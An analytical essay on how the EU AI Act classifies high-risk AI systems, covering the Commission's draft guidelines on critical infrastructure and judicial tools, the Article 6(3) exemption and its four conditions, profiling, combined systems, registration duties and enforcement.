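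The draft is also unclear about whether AI can be a safety component if the infrastructure can function without it. The Commission describes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as an additional safety component, comparable to an emergency button, and notes that the infrastructure can function without it. For traffic analysis and road maintenance, the Commission gives the same fact as a reason why the AI is not a safety component.

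The directive defines critical infrastructure by the assets needed to provide an essential service, but the Commission has added a requirement that the operator be officially identified. The same pressure-monitoring system could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at a neighbouring one, because only the first has been identified by its government. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 67, where the Commission says that classification under Article 6(2) has a uniform effect in all member states.

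Providers must classify a system before they sell it, but they may not know which customers have been identified as critical, because that status can be confidential. The Commission responds that providers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that critical operators can require compliance in their contracts without revealing their status. This may work for large utilities with experienced procurement teams, but it makes the buyer largely responsible for ensuring that the provider applies the right rules.

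### Assistance to judges

Point 8(a) covers AI that assists a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law and in applying the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. These uses are included because bias, errors or opacity in the system could affect a judgment, and with it the right to a fair trial.

The European Commission distinguishes finding legal sources from interpreting them. A tool that retrieves statutes or searches case law by keyword is outside the use case. A tool that suggests relevant precedents based on the facts of a case, or draws a legal argument from several sources, is likely to be high-risk, even if it doesn't recommend a verdict. Tools for anonymising judgments or handling court administration are also outside the use case.

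The distinction is sensible in principle but may be difficult to apply to current research software. Many legal search tools also summarise the results and explain why a precedent matters. The Commission says that advanced search tools are "in general" not covered, but it counts identifying the relevant legal aspects and summarising the text as a sign of interpretation. If a court buys a search engine, a later update that adds AI summaries could make the search engine high-risk.

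As with the monitoring of workers, the Commission reads "and" as "or", so a system is covered if it assists with either research and interpretation or the application of the law. The literal reading would exclude a system that interprets the law for a judge but leaves her to apply it, even though the interpretation may decide the case. The Commission's broader reading is more persuasive here because the risk the legislators identified is present at both stages.

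Whether the use case covers a system depends on whom the system serves. A lawyer's AI tool for preparing court documents is not covered, because the lawyer acts for a client. A court-appointed expert may be acting on the court's behalf, so AI used for that expert's report can be high-risk. An expert appointed by one of the parties is not acting on the court's behalf. The same analytical software can therefore be classified differently depending on who appointed the expert, although a judge may rely on either report.

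### How people classify systems in practice

Little research has tested how well people apply these rules. *Self-Service or Not* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) is the closest test. It describes a web tool that takes users through the Act's risk categories as a series of questions. The researchers tried the tool with 78 employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified a real AI system from their work while researchers watched, and the other 67 used the tool alone.

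Twenty-one of the 67 reported trouble with particular questions. Nine of them named the question on product law and third-party conformity assessment, which belongs to Article 6(1). In the observed sessions, people also struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component". Those with a clearly defined purpose found classification easier. Only half of those who answered the follow-up questions afterwards felt confident using the tool without help.

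The results support the Commission's decision to provide many examples, since users opened definitions and examples more often than other help. But Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence, not whether the answers were right or whether two people would classify the same system alike. They also collected their data before February 2025, so the participants could not have used the draft guidelines. An earlier experiment by Hanif and colleagues tested the accuracy of people without legal training, but on a version of the Act that later changed.

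*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested an automated classifier on a related task, sorting generated descriptions of AI systems by risk level. Of the systems the classifier labelled high-risk, 82% belonged in that category, and it found 88% of those that did. The artificial scenarios may be tidier than real products. Neither this benchmark nor the study of employees measures how many systems on the market fall under Annex III.

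A more useful study would ask several providers and authorities to classify the same real systems, with and without the guidelines, and compare their answers. The grid and credit examples would be a good place to start.

### How the list can change

Article 7 lets the Commission add or modify use cases through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that this comparison requires the Commission to assess the risk.

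Car insurance shows the difference between interpreting the list and changing it. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and the Commission accepts that this leaves out motor policies. If evidence showed that AI pricing was shutting people out of car insurance they needed to get to work, the Commission could not extend the list by adding an example to the guidelines. It would have to show that the service belongs to area 5 and that the risk is comparable, and then adopt a delegated act.

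The Commission can also remove a use case under Article 7, but only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. Adding a ninth area would require the legislators to amend the Act.

Article 112, in its 2024 version, requires the Commission to consider once a year whether the list needs changing and to report its findings to Parliament and the Council. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether to extend the existing areas or add new ones. The first such report is due only eight months after the high-risk rules begin to apply to Annex III systems, which leaves little time to learn from their use.

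## The exemption for Annex III systems and its limits

An AI system can match an Annex III use case and still avoid the high-risk requirements if its provider can show that it performs only a minor task. The European Commission calls this exemption in Article 6(3) the "filter". It was not in the original proposal for the Act, and legislators argued over it for much of 2023.

### How the exemption entered the Act

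In April 2021 the Commission proposed classifying every system on the Annex III list as high-risk. Parliament and the Council of the European Union both wanted to exempt some of these systems, but in different ways. *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note the Council wrote for its negotiations with Parliament and the Commission, contains both versions side by side.

In December 2022 the Council proposed exempting systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the relevant action or decision and so unlikely to lead to a significant risk. The Commission would have defined "purely accessory" later. In June 2023 Parliament proposed that an Annex III system be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. Under its proposal, a provider that thought its system posed no such risk had to notify an authority and give reasons, and the authority had three months to object. A provider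 that misclassified its system and launched it before the three months ended faced a fine.

The Council's presidency proposed a compromise in September 2023. Annex III systems would be high-risk by default, but a provider could assess its own system against three criteria and conclude that it was not. The presidency dropped the advance notification, but the provider would have to keep its assessment, register the system and accept random checks. Parliament still wanted looser criteria, to give providers more freedom. The talks of 2 and 3 October ended without agreement on classification, as the Council of the European Union recorded in a second note two weeks later.

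Civil society groups wanted the 2021 rule back. AlgorithmWatch's *Statement with 118 organizations* describes the exemption as a "dangerous loophole", because a company would decide for itself whether the law applied to it. Amnesty International, which published the same statement, warned of "high legal uncertainty" about which systems were high-risk. The objection to self-assessment was less fair to Parliament's version, which would have given an authority three months to respond, as Amnesty International (2023) acknowledged in an endnote. The final Act is closer to what the groups feared, since no authority reviews the provider's conclusion before the system goes on sale.

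Parliament's own lawyers had doubts too. Press reports mentioned a legal opinion of 13 October 2023. Schmalenberger requested access to it in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’* (2023) and learned that the document was only an informal "non-paper". Leading members of Parliament kept the exemption despite the criticism, according to Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act*. Later that month the negotiators agreed on the wording of Article 6, as reported in Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023). The adopted Act has four conditions instead of three and does not exempt any system that profiles people.

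### The four conditions

A provider needs to meet only one of the four conditions. The European Commission interprets all of them narrowly, because they allow an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights.

Point (a) covers narrow procedural tasks, such as converting, sorting or restructuring data. The Commission's example is a system that sorts school and university applications by the grade or level each applicant has chosen. The system must not evaluate the content. A system that scores or ranks the material, or marks some of it as more useful, influences the assessment and probably fails the condition.

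Point (b) covers systems that improve the result of a completed human activity. The system may only refine that result. A tool that flags contradictions in an official's finished report can qualify, but a tool that proposes a substantially different decision cannot. The Commission adds that the improvement should not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. This condition is difficult to reconcile with allowing tools to flag errors, because an official alerted to a wrong date in a decision refusing a benefit may correct it and grant the benefit. The Commission could reply that the official made the change, but it doesn't discuss the case.

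Point (c) lets a system play a larger part by comparing a completed human assessment with earlier ones and reporting deviations, after which a person may revise the assessment. The system may not derive criteria from past decisions and use them to propose a new outcome. A person must also carry out a "proper" review, which means reconsidering the evidence behind the original assessment alongside the system's output. The system must therefore give information about the discrepancy, not just a warning. The Commission's example is a tool that analyses officials' past eligibility checks for quality control, without proposing outcomes in live cases.

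Point (d) covers preparatory tasks, which take place before the assessment begins, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. In the Commission's example, a system gives an official the legal provisions and internal guidance relevant to decisions on public benefits. This information is general, and the official still has to analyse the claim. A system that evaluates the individual case or recommends an outcome is not preparatory.

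The Commission's general explanation of the conditions does not cover summaries of an individual's file, a common use of language models. A summary need not recommend anything, but it isn't general information, and the official may never read what it leaves out. Recital 53 of the Act lists "processing" among preparatory functions, so a provider can argue that the exemption applies. A cautious provider would not rely on that argument where officials are likely to read the summary instead of the file.

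### A visa-file system, step by step

Annex III covers AI that helps authorities examine visa applications. A consulate might use a system that scans each file, converts the documents to searchable text, marks exact duplicates and sorts the documents into fixed folders, such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary". The officer still sees every document, and the system does not indicate which ones matter. The Commission accepts that such a system can be exempt under point (a).

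The vendor then adds a feature that labels documents "useful" or "less useful". The system loses the exemption, even though it still makes no decisions and the officer can still open every document. A "less useful" label gives her a reason to skip a letter from the applicant's employer, which may be the best evidence that the applicant will return home. The system would also lose the exemption if it hid documents, ranked them by evaluating their content, suggested next steps or assessed credibility.

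The Commission is more lenient toward a system that flags incomplete forms for return to the applicant. Flagging can still be a narrow procedural task, even though a mistaken flag would delay an application. It does not affect the officer's judgment on the visa, and the Commission appears to give that more weight than the delay.

### Profiling

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law. The European Commission divides it into three elements, all of which must be present:

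- The processing is automated, which is always true of an AI system.
- It uses personal data.
- Its objective is to evaluate personal aspects of an individual, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour.

Most disputes will concern the third element, evaluation, which involves some prediction, assessment or judgment about a person. Grouping people by age, sex or height is therefore not necessarily profiling. A customs system that uses container numbers, routes and payment methods to estimate whether goods break import rules does not profile anyone, because it assesses the consignment, not a person.

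The Commission's example of profiling is a tool that checks hiring decisions before recruitment is complete. It looks for deviations from the company's earlier decisions, which could bring it under point (c). But it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, which is profiling, so the tool is high-risk. Although the recruitment use case exists mainly to protect applicants, the Act refers to the profiling of "natural persons" without limiting it to those the decision concerns. A tool that evaluates recruiters' performance may also fall under the separate use case on monitoring workers.

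The rule leaves little scope for relying on point (c). Recital 53 gives the example of a system that detects anomalies in a teacher's grading pattern, but grading is part of a teacher's performance at work, so a system that reports that she marks more harshly than her colleagues comes close to evaluating her. The Commission's example on eligibility checks avoids this problem by specifying that the tool does not evaluate staff. A provider that relies on point (c) would be safer if its tool reported on decisions rather than on the people who made them.

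The profiling rule also excludes the central Annex III uses from the exemption. A system that scores job applicants or borrowers evaluates personal aspects of them, so its provider cannot exempt it by describing the score as preparatory.

### Systems made of several parts

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into modules that each perform a minor task. In paragraph 75 of the draft, the Commission treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. If the combined system serves an Annex III use, it is high-risk, and exemptions for single modules do not apply. The Commission repeats the rule in paragraph 90 for a system that meets one of the four conditions on its own.

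The same applies to AI agents, which carry out linked actions with some independence. An employer might use four of them in recruitment. One extracts dates and qualifications from CVs, another calculates years of experience, a third compares the total with the job description, and a fourth sends interview invitations to those who meet the threshold. Together the agents determine who gets an interview. Assessing them one by one would miss this, because a step such as extracting dates looks like a narrow procedural task on its own.

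Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the individual case. The visa-file sorter meets this test if officers simply read the folders, but it becomes part of a high-risk system if its text goes into a module that scores applicants' credibility.

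This is a sensible way to prevent circumvention, but it is harder to apply when the modules come from different companies. The maker of a CV-reading tool may not know what its customers connect to it. Paragraph 75 refers to components "configured as intended to be used" for an Annex III purpose, which suggests that responsibility lies with whoever combines them. An employer that builds a recruitment system from components that were not high-risk could therefore become its provider under the change-of-purpose rule in Article 25. The Commission does not say this explicitly in its paragraphs on combined systems.

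### Whether a significant risk still matters

Article 6(3) opens by exempting an Annex III system that does not pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The next sentence provides that this rule "shall apply where any of the following conditions is fulfilled". In paragraph 88 of the draft guidelines, the Commission concludes that meeting one condition is enough, even if some risk remains, and that there is no separate assessment of whether the risk is significant.

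The opening words can be read more strictly, as requiring a provider to meet a condition and also show that no significant risk exists. For example, a tool might remove duplicates from asylum files. The recital lists detecting duplicates as an example of a narrow procedural task, but if the tool mistakes a new medical report for an old one and removes it, the applicant could lose important evidence. On the stricter reading, the provider would have to consider that danger before claiming the exemption.

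The Commission's reading fits the text better. The phrase "shall apply where" makes the conditions the trigger for the exemption, and it would be odd for the legislators to list conditions if every provider also had to carry out an open-ended risk assessment. The drafting history also supports this reading. Parliament proposed significant risk as the test in 2023, and the compromise replaced it with criteria that a provider could check. The Commission can also amend the conditions through delegated acts, which suggests that exempting a harmless system that meets none of them requires changing the law rather than reading it generously.

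In the same paragraph, however, the Commission narrows this concession by requiring providers to interpret the conditions in the light of the opening words, so that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome. The duplicate remover would probably not qualify for the exemption on this ground, since the Commission's visa example excludes systems that hide documents. A provider does not have to assess every risk separately, but it does have to consider how its system could affect the decision, and it would be wise to record its conclusion.

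Those who want a wider exemption can argue that these conditions cover little. A system that gives case-specific advice to an official is high-risk even if the official checks every line, although its output might have counted as "purely accessory" under the Council's 2022 text. Parliament's negotiators also wanted to leave more to providers. In contrast, 118 organisations objected to self-assessment, and their objection applies to the draft as much as to the 2023 text. It is stronger now because the Commission accepts in paragraph 88 that an exempt system may still carry some risk.

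The Commission has drawn the conditions for the exemption tightly enough to exclude most systems that would affect a decision. Widening them to cover advice on individual cases would bring back the problem that a busy official tends to follow the advice. But the critics of self-assessment have the better case, because the provider applies the conditions to its own product and gains from a favourable answer. How much that matters depends on what others can check afterwards.

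### Documentation and registration

If the exemption applies, neither the provider nor the deployer has to meet the obligations in Chapter III for that system. Under Article 6(4), the provider must still document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service, and must register the system in an EU database. The European Commission expects the assessment to cover four matters:

- the system's intended purpose;
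- why the system falls within Annex III;
- which of the four conditions it meets, and why;
- why it does not profile people.

The provider must be able to produce this document whenever a market surveillance authority asks for it. The Commission also encourages organisations that buy AI systems to check the database for any use of the exemption. The list does not include other systems to which the product might be connected, although such connections can be decisive under paragraph 75. A provider would do well to add them.

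In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty for exempt systems. Parliament and the Council kept the duty but reduced the information required. They explain in the recitals to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 that registration remains "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but should be simpler and more proportionate because these systems do not pose a significant risk.

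The legislators deleted points 7 and 9 of Section B of Annex VIII from the required information. In the 2024 Act, point 7 was a short summary of why the provider considered its system not to be high-risk, and point 9 was a list of the member states where the system was available. The provider must still name the condition it relies on. A job applicant who looks up an exempt recruitment tool could therefore learn that its provider claims it performs a "preparatory task", but not the reasons for that claim.

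This saves providers very little work, because they must write the full assessment anyway and a summary would take only a few more sentences. The public loses the only part of the entry that would let an outsider question the claim. National authorities can no longer see from the database whether a system is on sale in their country. Providers register systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a non-public section, so a visa applicant could not look up the file-sorting system at all.

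### Reclassification and fines

Article 80 lets a market surveillance authority evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the provider has wrongly claimed the exemption. The authority must base its evaluation on the conditions in Article 6(3) and on the Commission's guidelines. Providers therefore have good reason to follow the guidelines' narrow readings of the four conditions, even though the guidelines are not binding.

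If the authority concludes that the system is high-risk, it requires the provider to bring it into compliance and take corrective action. A provider can be fined if it fails to do so in time or if it misclassified its system to circumvent the requirements. An honest mistake therefore leads first to an order to correct it, and a careful assessment written before the launch is the provider's best evidence of good faith. Fines for breaching a provider's main obligations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps.

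The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for checking most systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same group. The AI Office is also responsible for AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. If a model developer sells a CV-processing tool built on its own model and claims the exemption, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, will examine the claim. Exceptions to the AI Office's responsibility include systems used in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

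The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority and may fine a company for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, even if that provision is not on the Act's main list of offences. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until a company complies with certain decisions. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

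These checks work best against providers that admit their system falls within Annex III. A provider that decides its system falls outside Annex III does not have to document an assessment under Article 6(4) or register the system. Claiming that a borderline product is outside Annex III is therefore more attractive than claiming the exemption, and it leaves the authorities without a database entry to start from.
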